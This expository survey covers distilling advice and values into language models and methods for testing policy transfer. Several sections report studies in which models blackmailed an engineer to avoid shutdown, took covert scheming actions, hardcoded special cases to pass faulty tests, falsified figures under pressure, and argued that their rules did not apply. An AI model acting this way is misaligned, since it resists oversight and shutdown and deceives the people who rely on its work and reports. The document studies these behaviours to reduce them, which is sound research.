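### What the model knows before it replies

Instruct may represent internally that a situation calls for a challenge and still write something reassuring. To test this, Kumar and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on a model's internal state after the model had read the post but before it wrote anything. The probe predicted which of the three constructive personas fit.

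| Model | Probe's accuracy | Accuracy of the replies |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct | 65.4% | 30.8% |
| Student trained on human replies | 67.8% | 23.4% |
| Best student | 62.3% | 44.9% |

These figures average the accuracy for the three personas. The gap was largest for challenges. In Instruct, the probe identified 75% of the Stoic cases, but only 5% of the replies to those cases were Stoic. The best recipe improved the replies without making the fitting approach easier to read from the model's state, so it seems mainly to have taught the student to use information it already had.

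The comparison exaggerates the gap, though, because the probe chose among three personas, while a reply could also be Enabler or Doomer, which always counted as wrong. A probe that used only the input embeddings, the model's initial representations of the words, reached 59.9%. Much of the information is therefore in the wording of the post, and the probe's success doesn't show that the model uses it.

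Changing the model's internal state directly was less effective than training. Kumar and colleagues built a direction from replies that challenged people constructively and added it to Instruct's internal state as it wrote. The rate of challenges rose from 16% to 39% where they were needed and from 1% to 5% where they weren't. Pushing the model away from sycophancy raised the rate of needed challenges only to 20%. Trying to turn the imitation student's Doomer replies into Stoic ones lowered the quality of its advice.

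### Labels and outcomes

These results depend heavily on the boundary between Stoic and Doomer, which the judges place differently. Of the same 1,652 human replies, GPT-5.4-nano classed 12% as Stoic and 26% as Doomer, while Gemma classed 33% as Stoic and 9% as Doomer. On replies that one of the researchers labeled by hand, GPT-5.4-nano matched the researcher's *E* score only 47% of the time. The claim that imitation turns challenge into cynicism is therefore less certain than the finding that people disliked the imitators' advice.

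The human replies aren't a reliable standard either. People can upvote a reply for being confident, funny or cruel, and the experts in *When AI Gives Advice* preferred models' advice to the top-voted replies. Anyone who turns a Doomer reply into a Stoic target is assuming that the person asking needed a challenge and that the original reply only delivered it badly.

In both of Kumar and colleagues' studies, raters judged other people's problems and predicted what would help, but neither study followed people who received the advice. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) shows why such predictions need testing. In this trial of 2,302 people in the UK, about 75% of those who discussed a personal problem with GPT-4o later said they had followed its advice. After two to three weeks, the people who had discussed a problem had no better well-being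 than those who had chatted with GPT-4o about hobbies.

A trial can also vary the approach. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to a sycophantic, challenging or neutral AI, or to none. Those with an AI had 12 conversations over three weeks about questionable decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The sycophantic AI's effect on how people felt about human interaction developed over time, so a rater who reads a single reply could easily miss it. Kumar and colleagues' best student would need a similar trial to show whether its greater willingness to challenge people helps them.

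## Training on the reasons for good conduct

Kumar and colleagues trained a model to give better advice. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, instead used advice as training data to change how the model itself acts.

In 2025 Anthropic found that models from several companies sometimes did serious harm in fictional tests. In one test, an AI agent learns from company emails that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models, including Claude, threatened to reveal the affair. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, traced the problem to gaps in Claude's safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chat conversations. They think that when the model had tools and no user to talk to, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave, much of it from science fiction. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved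 more often when the test gave the AI a name other than Claude, which fits this account.

### Examples that explain the choice

Kutasov and colleagues measured misconduct as the average over three tests that tempted the model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Sonnet 4's rate was 22%. They first had Claude act in thousands of similar situations and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which it resisted. Training on these lowered the rate only to 15%.

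They then collected new transcripts with an extra instruction in the prompt to think carefully about the role of AI agents, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. They removed the instruction before training, as in context distillation. The model resisted temptation in both sets of transcripts, but it wrote more about its ethical reasons in the second. In one transcript from that set, an agent could save itself by falsifying performance data. The agent wrote that the measure was unfair, but that changing the data would still be falsification and it should object through the proper channels. Training on these transcripts lowered the rate to about 3%.

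The best dataset consisted of "difficult advice" conversations, which contained no temptations for the AI. In each one, a user who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight asks Claude what to do. For example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether to let automated defenses affect 20% or 25% of the network without human approval, instead of 10%. Claude declines to name a figure, explains why the decision belongs with the people responsible for the grid, and suggests ways to speed up approval.

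| Training data | Size | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None (Sonnet 4) | – | 22% |
| Test-like situations, temptation resisted | 30M tokens | 15% |
| Test-like situations, with ethical reasoning | 29M tokens | about 3% |
| The same, larger set | 85M tokens | about 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3M tokens | about 1% |
| Difficult advice without the final rewrite | – | 19% |

The difficult-advice set matched a set 28 times its size. To make it, Claude wrote dilemmas based on sections of its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and behave. Claude revised each question, then drafted a reply with instructions to follow the constitution. Finally, it reread the conversation alongside the relevant section and rewrote the reply to fit that section better. Leaving the questions unrevised raised misconduct only to 2%, but skipping the final rewrite raised it to 19%, hardly better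 than no training.

The student in these experiments learned from explanations addressed to the user, because Claude's hidden reasoning was switched off in all of the datasets. These explanations are close to post-hoc rationales, since the model that rewrote each reply already knew which principles the reply had to follow. Training nevertheless changed how the student reasoned in the tests. Models that chose blackmail often justified it by their goal. In the example Anthropic published, a model trained on difficult advice weighed five options, rejected blackmail as a betrayal of basic ethical principles, and accepted the shutdown.

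### Other explanations for the improvement

The final rewrite changed the advice as well as the reasons for it, so the student may have learned from better replies rather than from the reasons. The same problem affects the test-like transcripts, where the extra instruction led the model to speak up through proper channels as well as to explain itself. Removing the reasons from the rewritten replies while keeping the advice would separate the two effects, but Kutasov and colleagues don't report such a test. They also tried selecting test-like transcripts with a preference model, which predicts which replies people will like, and this worked even less well than selecting for good behavior. This is only weak evidence against general quality as the explanation, because the preference model judged these situations poorly.

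The advice data also resembled the tests more than their format suggests. The prompt that generated the dilemmas described the behavior the researchers were worried about, a model taking extreme action to advance its interests. But training on the unrewritten replies, which answered similar dilemmas, barely helped, so the choice of subject can't fully explain the improvement.

Alternatively, training on dilemmas may make a model more likely to suspect that a temptation is a test. Sonnet 4 couldn't have read about the blackmail scenario, which Anthropic published after the model finished pretraining, but it could still have noticed that the situation was artificial. Training on the unrewritten replies exposed the student to dilemmas without much effect, which is some evidence against this explanation too. Researchers could check it directly by measuring how often each trained model suspects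 a test and whether its conduct changes when it does.

The improvement extended beyond the three tests. In a broader automated assessment, the model trained on difficult advice had the lowest overall rate of misbehavior, lower than those of the models trained on test-like situations. Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on test-like situations and almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't trained on them.

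Good conduct can also generalize without a teacher's explanations. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with realistic conversations. A grader scored each reply against criteria for traits such as truthfulness and caution about risks. Compared with a model that had the same amount of ordinary training, the new model scored higher on 44 of 53 evaluations, and its average across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. When the added conversations were all about health, the model still improved on 17 evaluations unrelated to health, including tests of deception and of cheating on code.

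Jagadeesh and colleagues gave the student no worked explanations to copy, so such explanations can't be necessary for this kind of generalization. But some criteria rewarded the student for giving explanations of its own. For instance, in a conversation about updating warehouse robots, the reply had to state the remaining risk plainly. Neither study compares rewarded conduct with explained conduct in the same situations.

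### Deliberative alignment

Anthropic left hidden reasoning out of these datasets, but OpenAI had already trained models on hidden reasoning about rules. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes the method it used for its o-series reasoning models:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. The model receives requests together with the relevant safety rules, and writes its reasoning and a reply.
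3. A second model, which can also read the rules, filters the results. OpenAI then removes the rules from the prompts.
4. The first model trains by SFT on the remaining requests, reasoning and replies.
5. Reinforcement learning follows, with rewards from the model that can read the rules.

Earlier methods used written rules only to label or grade examples, so the student had to infer the rules from the labels. This method trains the student to recall and apply the rules. In OpenAI's example, a user writes in a simple cipher to ask for a payment method that the police can't trace. o1 decodes the message, recalls the policy on helping people break the law, and refuses.

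OpenAI reports that o1 resisted attempts to get around its rules better than GPT-4o and other leading models of the time, while refusing fewer harmless requests. It also reports that o1 generalized well to unfamiliar safety situations. However, o1 reasons before it replies and GPT-4o doesn't, so this comparison can't show how much of the gain came from training on the rules.

OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, later applied the method to scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers don't want. They trained models to reason about anti-scheming principles before acting, then measured how often they took covert actions, which OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* defines as deliberately withholding or distorting task-relevant information. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) reports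 that the rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 13.0% to 0.4% across 26 evaluations. Apollo Research warns that models increasingly recognize such evaluations as tests, which makes the result harder to interpret.

The method works less reliably when the teacher and student are different models. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) trained six students on safety reasoning from several open reasoning models. Larger teachers wrote safer replies but didn't always produce safer students. The students learned to reason about safety but still gave some harmful replies, often after such reasoning. Pathmanathan and Huang also sampled eight replies to each harmful request. For many of the requests that had first drawn an unsafe reply, more than half of the samples were safe.

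When the student produced unsafe replies, its internal state also stayed closer to that of the original model before the training. Picking the reply whose internal state was farthest from the original model's reduced successful attacks by an average of 28% to 35%, depending on the benchmark, but it also lowered math scores by 8% and general knowledge scores by 11%. This suggests that the new reasoning was added to the student's old policy without fully replacing it.

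### Documents that explain the rules

A developer can also explain the intended conduct before demonstrating it. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about a model spec, a text that describes how a model should behave. This stage, called midtraining, comes between pretraining and fine-tuning on conversations.

The simplest experiment used conversations in which an assistant prefers some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. Those preferences could come from valuing cheap, accessible goods or from favoring American ones. The researchers gave one copy of Llama 3.1 8B documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and another copy documents that explained them by loyalty to America. Both copies then trained on the same cheese conversations. Afterward, the first preferred cheaper options in art, transport and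 fashion, and the second took more pro-American political positions.

This experiment is a cleaner test of explanations than the difficult-advice experiment because the demonstrations were identical. Explanations also determined which rule the agent learned in Lampinen and colleagues' odd-one-out experiment. The documents had a weaker effect alone than when combined with the cheese conversations.

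Li, Wichers and colleagues next wrote a spec about self-preservation. It explained, for example, how fear of being shut down can distort judgment. They tested the models as email agents that discover they may be replaced and can prevent it by leaking data or putting an employee in danger. The fine-tuning data were ordinary conversations with no tools.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, misconduct | Qwen3-32B, misconduct |
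|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with reasoning, as in deliberative alignment | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

The advantage of the documents shrinks with more data. With 80,000 conversations, Qwen3-32B came close to zero misconduct with or without the documents, provided the conversations included reasoning. The main benefit of the documents was then that the model needed about a tenth as many of these conversations with them to do equally well.

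The researchers also compared explaining rules with adding more of them. One spec stated five rules, a second explained the values behind the same five, and a third, as long as the second, split them into many detailed subrules. Both longer specs reduced misconduct, but explanations did more to prevent what the researchers call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its rules to justify harm. For Qwen2.5-32B, policy misuse fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with subrules.

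Kutasov and colleagues had similar success training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs. Together these lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness.

But OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a largely negative result. OpenAI trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents in which AIs behave well, and another on documents in which they behave badly. The documents included the AIs' reasons for rejecting the alternative. After further training in math and code, the two copies behaved about equally well in most chat tests, and both did as well as or better than a copy trained on neither set. In tests with tools, all three had about the same average score. OpenAI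 suggests that documents of either kind may make AI misconduct more salient to a model, and says future work should check whether they also make models better at recognizing when they are being tested.

The two sets of results are compatible. OpenAI's documents described fictional choices rather than the rules for the model being trained, and OpenAI did not follow them with demonstrations of good conduct. Li, Wichers and colleagues got their best results by combining documents with demonstrations.

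A developer also can't rely on the wording of a value to predict what else training on it will change. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained models on single values taken from Claude's constitution and measured the effect on the others. The similarity between two values' written descriptions hardly predicted whether training on one would strengthen the other, with a correlation of 0.05. The similarity between the model's internal activity when it acted on each value predicted this better, with a correlation of 0.45.

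### Acceptable answers with bad reasons

If training on good reasons can improve a model's conduct, training on bad reasons might damage it, even when every answer is acceptable. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (2025) tested this with coding problems that each included an incorrect test. A program could pass that test only by treating its input as a special case, which is a form of reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the grading).

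The researchers told GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests even if it had to add special cases, and it added them 28% of the time. They sampled ten attempts at each problem, selected honest solutions and checked them by hand, leaving 146 examples. They then deleted the instruction from the prompts and trained GPT-4o-mini on its own reasoning and honest code. On new problems of the same kind, it cheated more often than before training. When they left the instruction in the training prompts, it cheated less often.

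The reasoning contains a likely cause. In one example, a test gave 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. The model's reasoning included the idea of adding a condition to satisfy the test, but the function it then wrote was correct. Half of the traces mentioned the tests, and 32% included an intention to pass them. Even so, seven of ten traces that a researcher drew at random looked innocent.

Subliminal learning could also have contributed, since GPT-4o-mini trained on its own text, so the researchers trained other OpenAI models on the same examples. Cheating rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often before training. Each model cheated more than it did when trained with the instruction left in the prompts, so the effect isn't purely subliminal. The researchers didn't train a student on the code alone, which would have shown whether the reasoning was responsible.

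The results for GPT-4.1 suggest that a model learns from how an example differs from what it would otherwise have written. A model that rarely cheats usually writes honest solutions already, so the new part of the example is the thinking about how to satisfy a faulty test, whereas the honest solution is the bigger change for a model that often cheats. In a related result, Kutasov and colleagues report that training had a stronger effect when they put an instruction to be ruthless before the well-behaved replies. Such an instruction normally makes a model misbehave more, so good conduct after it is a bigger change.

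### Reciting principles and acting on them

A student could learn to state good reasons without acting on them. In *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) tested for this by asking models about the same situation in two ways. In one situation, a hospital will lose a bonus that pays for three jobs unless its average emergency wait is below 30 minutes, and the true figure is 38. When asked what an employee named Dana should do, OLMo-3-7B answered that Dana should report 38 minutes. When told that it was Dana, the model entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts.

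OLMo-3-7B took the action it had judged wrong in about one in five situations. The comparison isn't quite equal, because the model could reason before it judged but had to choose its action by giving a single letter. But it contradicted itself less often when Reblitz-Richardson removed the pressure and kept the format, so the format isn't the whole cause. Training also made a difference, since of two assistants built on the same Llama 3.1 base model, Meta's showed a gap between judgment and action, while Tulu 3, from another developer, showed none that the test could detect.

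When OLMo-3-7B reasoned about the stakes before acting, its actions came closer to its judgment, which gives some support to deliberative alignment. But reasoning still moved the model towards obeying a written rule when doing so would harm someone else. Training a model to reason about its rules may therefore protect people only as well as the rules do.

*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found a related gap in role-play. Models correctly identified the action that fitted a named value 88.7% of the time, but did worse when told to answer as a person who strongly held that value.

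Kutasov and colleagues checked whether their models had only learned to recite the constitution. Those that remembered more of it also tended to blackmail less, so they had learned more than its text. But the models answered "what does Claude think?" and "what do you think?" differently, and this gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

After later training, a model may no longer act on principles that it still endorses in conversation. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. They trained a model on documents about dispatchers that follow a charter with rules for sharing out work fairly, then on 8,192 assignments in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest. When the charter later conflicted with the lowest cost, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers then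 trained a new model with 2% of the assignments replaced by ones in which the dispatcher chose the cheapest crew against the charter. This model followed the charter only 13% of the time, though its conversations showed about the same knowledge and endorsement of the charter as the first model's.

This result is somewhat less alarming than it looks, because "choose the cheapest crew" fitted all of the new examples, while the charter fitted only 98% of them, the same share as the wrong rule in the adviser example. Still, it shows that a few examples can outweigh many explanatory documents, so a developer has to check that the demonstrations follow the principles.

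Baines and colleagues also tested rules that the documents described but the assignments never required. In this test, all the assignments followed the charter. The documents raised compliance with the undemonstrated rules from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. The documents helped less when the researchers replaced worked examples of those rules with general descriptions. Most of these results come from single training runs in one artificial setting.

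Rewards for bad conduct are a harder test than a few stray examples. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, to follow a set of rules that included avoiding harm. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for answering harmful requests phrased as math problems. Halfway through the reinforcement learning, models that had learned the rules gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests, compared with 82% for one that hadn't. By the end, the rates were about the same.

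The models still used the language of the rules when they broke them. In 92% of their harmful answers, they first argued that the rules didn't apply, for instance because a homemade blade was "just a small weapon". The model without the rule training argued this way in 34% of its harmful answers. The models in *Thought Crime* made similar excuses.

Khursheed and colleagues also compared rules with and without reasons, and found little difference. But the reasons were odd. The model was to avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI, which gives little ground for refusing a request that no one else will see. Li, Wichers and colleagues used reasons more closely tied to each rule and found that they greatly reduced this kind of excuse, but they didn't then reward their models for breaking the rules. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would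 stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating.

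## How to test whether a policy was transferred

Khursheed and colleagues' models kept citing their rules while breaking them, so a student's description of its policy is weak evidence of the policy it follows. Better tests compare the student's behavior with the teacher's, check whether the student's decisions depend on the reasons it gives, or examine the internals of both models. The tests below are ordered roughly from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

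### Accuracy and agreement

A teacher and a student that both score 90% can still give different answers to 20% of the questions, if they never miss the same one. Agreement, also called fidelity, is the share of questions on which the student gives the same answer as the teacher, whether or not that answer is correct.

Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) showed in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* that a student's accuracy and its agreement with its teacher can move in opposite directions. They distilled an image classifier into a student of the same design, which could in principle have matched it exactly, but the two agreed on less than 80% of new images. Adding synthetic training images raised the agreement but lowered the student's accuracy, because the student had started out more accurate than its teacher. When the teacher was a stronger ensemble of five networks, the best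 training recipe reached 86% agreement.

The main obstacle was that ordinary training didn't find a matching student, even though one existed. One student trained on heavily altered images agreed with its teacher on only about 60% of them. In another experiment, Stanton and colleagues started the student's parameters three eighths of the way from random values to the teacher's final ones, and agreement rose to nearly 100%.

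Agreement between student and teacher still tends to accompany the benefits of distillation. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found a strong correlation between the two when both models had the same architecture and the datasets were small, though no student matched its teacher perfectly.

High agreement can arise without transfer. If a teacher is 95% accurate, an unrelated model that is 75% accurate must agree with it on at least 70% of cases, while one that is 55% accurate can agree on at most 60%. Judged by agreement, the 75% model would look like the better copy, although neither model learned from the teacher. To account for this, Stanton and colleagues trained a control student in the same way on a different teacher. The control often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as that teacher's own student did.

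### Agreement on mistakes

Good models tend to reach the same right answers, so shared mistakes are better evidence of transfer. Suppose a teacher correctly answers 900 of 1,000 five-option questions. An unrelated model is also right 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent of the teacher's. On the 100 questions the teacher gets wrong, this model is wrong 10% of the time and picks the teacher's wrong option in a quarter of those cases, so the two agree 2.5% of the time. The table compares this model with a hypothetical student that has learned much of the teacher's policy.

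| Questions | Unrelated model agrees | Student agrees | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher is right | 90% | 95% | 1.06 |
| Teacher is wrong | 2.5% | 60% | 24 |

A shared mistake multiplies the odds of transfer by 24. A shared right answer multiplies them by 1.06, so about 59 shared right answers provide as much evidence as one shared mistake.

But real models' mistakes aren't independent. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, cite evidence that models from different companies choose the same wrong answers more often than their error rates predict. If half of all models fail on each of the teacher's 100 hard questions, and 80% of those choose the same wrong option as the teacher, an unrelated model will share 40% of the teacher's mistakes on average, and the ratio will fall from 24 to 1.5.

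A correction for chance has the form

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

Tieman and Markou estimate the expected agreement on wrong answers partly from how often other models give the same wrong answers to the same questions. The formula in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) assumes that wrong answers are spread evenly over the wrong options, so it would underestimate chance agreement on a question with one tempting wrong option.

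Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, compared distilled students with two controls, one trained without a teacher and one trained with the distillation loss but with equal probabilities for every class instead of the teacher's probabilities. In one set of image experiments, distillation raised agreement with the teacher's mistakes by about 12 percentage points over the better control, far more than it raised agreement with the teacher's correct answers. But the equal-probability control had the highest accuracy, 65.7% compared with 64.4% for the best distilled students, so judging transfer by accuracy alone would have wrongly favored that control.

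Mason-Williams and colleagues warn that distillation passes on a teacher's errors more readily than its correct answers. Part of that difference is probably a ceiling effect, since the controls already agreed with the teacher on most of its correct answers. They also planted a specific error in a text model, and its student copied it. A planted error is a strong test because an unrelated model would be unlikely to make the same one. The owl experiments on subliminal learning work the same way.

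A shared mistake shows that something specific to the teacher reached the student. It doesn't show which rule the student learned.

### Cases where rival policies disagree

To find out which rule a student follows, a tester needs cases where the candidate rules give different answers, such as the letters from the bank's loan applicants in the adviser example.

A tester can also create such cases by changing one feature at a time. Take a letter from a distressed person with a sound plan:

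| Edit | If the student goes by the plan | If the student goes by distress |
|---|---|---|
| Make the tone calm, keep the plan | Advice stays the same | Advice changes |
| Keep the tone, remove the savings | Advice changes | Advice stays the same |

*Circuit Distillation* (Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace, 2025) uses stories that suit this kind of test. In one, Sarah puts a book in a drawer and leaves the room, and Tom moves it to a shelf. The question is where Sarah believes the book is. A model that tracks what Sarah has seen will answer "the drawer", while one that just reports where the book is will answer "the shelf". If we edit the story so that Sarah stays and watches Tom move the book, only the first model should change its answer.

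The tester should give the same edited cases to the teacher. If the teacher bases its advice on distress, a student that has learned its policy will give bad advice on the same cases. Pan and colleagues' unseen decision forks measure whether a student picks the better direction, which isn't always the one its teacher would pick.

Passing a test rules out only the rival explanations that someone thought to check. Edits can also change more than the tester intended. For example, a calmer version of a letter might leave out a detail about money.

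### Whether the answer follows from the reasons

A student model can write out reasons without using them to decide on its answer. In *SCOTT* (2023), Wang, Wang and colleagues tried to measure and prevent this. Their teacher, a 20-billion-parameter model, saw the correct answer to each question and explained it. Their students were T5 models with 3 billion parameters.

Teachers often write empty explanations. Asked to explain why someone with back pain wouldn't enjoy picking strawberries, this one noted that the back is not a fruit. The researchers' remedy, contrastive decoding, favors words that depend on the answer. For each possible next token *t*, a program compares its probability when the teacher is given the right answer, *a*★, with its probability when the teacher is given a wrong one, *a*′:

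$$G(t) = \log \frac{P(t \mid q, a^\star, t_{<})}{P(t \mid q, a', t_{<})}$$

Here *q* is the question and *t*<sub>&lt;</sub> is the explanation so far. The program adds *G* to each token's ordinary probability and picks the token with the highest total. For the strawberry question, this produced an explanation about the spine supporting the body. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, human judges said 63% of the contrastive explanations supported the answer, compared with 48% of the ordinary ones.

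The second technique is counterfactual training. The teacher also explains a wrong answer as if it were right, and the student learns to give that wrong answer after reading the explanation. For example, one question asks whether black-tailed jackrabbits fear the European wildcat. The student should answer no if the explanation says that the wildcat doesn't hunt them, and yes if it says that the wildcat does. Since the question is the same both times, the student has to use the explanation. A tag tells the student whether each example is normal or counterfactual.

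To test the result, Wang and colleagues trained another model, the simulator, to predict the student's answers. The simulatability score is the simulator's accuracy when given the question and the student's reasons, minus its accuracy when given only the question. Each cell in the table gives this score in percentage points, followed by the student's own accuracy.

| Test | Ordinary explanations | Contrastive explanations | Contrastive, with counterfactual training |
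|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 10.6 / 75.2% | 16.0 / 75.3% | 17.9 / 75.4% |
| StrategyQA | 19.4 / 61.5% | 20.8 / 60.6% | 29.4 / 60.8% |
| CREAK (fact-checking) | 16.2 / 79.9% | 17.5 / 80.2% | 21.9 / 78.5% |
| QASC (science) | 41.4 / 65.0% | 42.7 / 64.0% | 45.3 / 63.5% |

The students' reasons predicted their answers better than before, while their accuracy hardly changed. But a student can raise its simulatability just by stating its answer in its reasons. The simple subtraction doesn't correct for this, although the measure it comes from was designed to.

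A more direct test is to change a student's reasons before it answers. Wang and colleagues replaced half the tokens in each student's reasons at random. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy fell by 12.3 points for the student trained on ordinary explanations and by 61.0 points for the one trained with both techniques. It fell by only 1.1 points for a student trained on explanations written by people, so that student's answers mostly didn't depend on its reasons. That student was also the most accurate of the trained students on all four tests.

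The 61-point drop exaggerates how much the last student relied on sound reasons. Accuracy fell to about 14%, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options, so the scrambled text probably also confused the student. Changing one fact in otherwise normal reasons would be a fairer test.

Even a student that passes may not have its teacher's policy, because the teacher's explanations in *SCOTT* were post-hoc rationales.

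### Finishing the teacher's solution

Another test is whether a student can continue the teacher's reasoning. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured this with a score they call prefix recovery. They showed a student the first 25%, 50% and 75% of a correct solution and sampled four continuations from each point. Prefix recovery is the share of these 12 continuations that reach the right answer.

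On the same 1,000 solutions, average recovery was 71.0% for a student with 0.6 billion parameters, 85.5% for one with 1.7 billion and 91.9% for one with 4 billion. The researchers divided the solutions into a fragile half and a robust half by how well the smallest student did on them. That student recovered 48.0% of the time on the fragile half and 94.0% on the robust half. The gap was widest, at 66 percentage points, when the student saw only the first quarter of a solution.

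For the 4-billion-parameter student, the overall gap between the halves was 14 points. Some narrowing was to be expected, because solutions chosen for one model's weaknesses usually look less extreme with another model.

The results suggest that choosing a teacher involves more than finding the strongest solver. Li, Guo and colleagues also measured, for each solution, how far SFT and reverse-KL distillation would push the student in different directions. For the smallest student, solutions with more conflict between the two methods tended to have lower recovery. Replacing a 4-billion-parameter teacher with an 8-billion-parameter one left the ranking of solutions by conflict almost unchanged for the smallest student (a correlation of 0.93), but changed it more for the 1.7-billion-parameter student (0.65). Which solutions had the most conflict therefore depended more on the student than on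 the teacher. The experiment didn't compare how much students learned from the two teachers.

Prefix recovery can be high because the student could have solved the problem anyway. A measure of the student's existing performance and the length of the solution together explained 60% of the variation in recovery. Subtracting the student's success rate without a prefix would help correct for this. The researchers measured recovery before distillation, so their results show which solutions a student is ready to learn from. Repeating the test on new problems after training would show whether the student had learned to follow the teacher's approach.

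For on-policy distillation, the opposite test, in which the teacher continues the student's attempts, also matters because the teacher has to judge the student's unfinished work. *Meet Students Where They Are* (2026) had Qwen3-4B solve competition problems alone and then continue a weaker student's attempts. Its average accuracy was 61.0% alone, 32.8% when continuing from the first quarter of an attempt, and 22.4% when continuing from the first 90%. A version of the teacher adapted to such attempts did worse alone (54.4%) but much better from the first quarter (50.5%).

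### Sequences of reasoning moves

*Cognitive Flow* (Matos, Silva and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2025) compares how teacher and student organize their reasoning. A language model labels each step of a reasoning trace as a move, such as breaking down the problem, calculating or verifying. A program then counts how often one move follows another. If DeepSeek-R1 checks its work after 40% of its calculations and a student does so after 10%, the counts show the difference even when both reach the right answer.

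One study compared R1 with three of its distilled students on 748 multiple-choice math questions. It also included QwQ-32B, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning instead of by copying R1. The table gives the KL divergence from R1's pattern of moves, so lower numbers mean a closer match.

| Questions | 70B student | 32B student | 14B student | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary | 1.615 | 1.827 | 1.356 | 0.268 |
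| High school | 0.065 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 0.074 |
| College | 0.423 | 0.783 | 0.293 | 0.260 |

On high-school questions, the students matched R1 closely, but QwQ, which was not R1's student, matched it about as well. A close match can therefore reflect a common way of solving such problems rather than transfer. On elementary questions, the students differed sharply from R1, partly because they spent less of their reasoning on verification.

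Matos and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning may produce more adaptable reasoning than distillation. One control model is weak evidence for that, and a model can resemble R1 without being adaptable. The method also measures only what the models write, so a student can score well even if its checks never change an answer.

### Inside the model

These tests cover only a sample of cases. If the same mechanism produces the answers in both models, we have more reason to expect them to agree on untested cases, including ones too rare or dangerous to test.

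Kumar and colleagues' probes of advice models suggest that a model may not use all the information it contains, so finding information inside a model doesn't show that it affects the answer. Stronger experiments change a component and measure the effect on the answer. These components are usually attention heads, the parts of a transformer that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. A circuit is a set of components that together carry out a task.

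Wadhwa and colleagues trained students to match a teacher's circuit. Their teacher was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and one task was to remember which object is in which box. The method, circuit distillation, has three steps:

1. The researchers find the teacher's heads that matter most for the task.
2. They pair each relevant head in the student with a teacher head whose removal has a similar effect on accuracy.
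3. The student trains on the teacher's answers, with a penalty when paired heads behave differently.

Heads in different models can't be compared number by number. The penalty instead uses centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two heads treat the same inputs as similar to one another. It runs from 0 to 1, and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{answers}} + \lambda \sum_{\text{pairs}} (1 - \mathrm{CKA})$$

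| Training of the 3B student | Objects in boxes | Characters' beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 58% |
| Answers only, same heads trained | 77% | 62% |
| Answers and paired heads | 82% | 65% |
| Answers and randomly paired heads | 63% | 49% |
| Teacher | 85% | 76% |

Higher accuracy doesn't prove that the mechanism transferred, so Wadhwa and colleagues examined a 1-billion-parameter student on new box problems. Circuit distillation raised the CKA of paired heads from 0.37 to 0.71, but it had trained those heads to increase their CKA. A better sign is that the heads that mattered most in the teacher came to matter more in the student. The correlation between the heads' effects in the two models was 0.18 before training, 0.27 after training on answers and 0.55 after circuit distillation, which is still far from a perfect match. Circuit distillation also requires access to the teacher's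 internals, a circuit that researchers have already identified, and a student that can already do the task a little.

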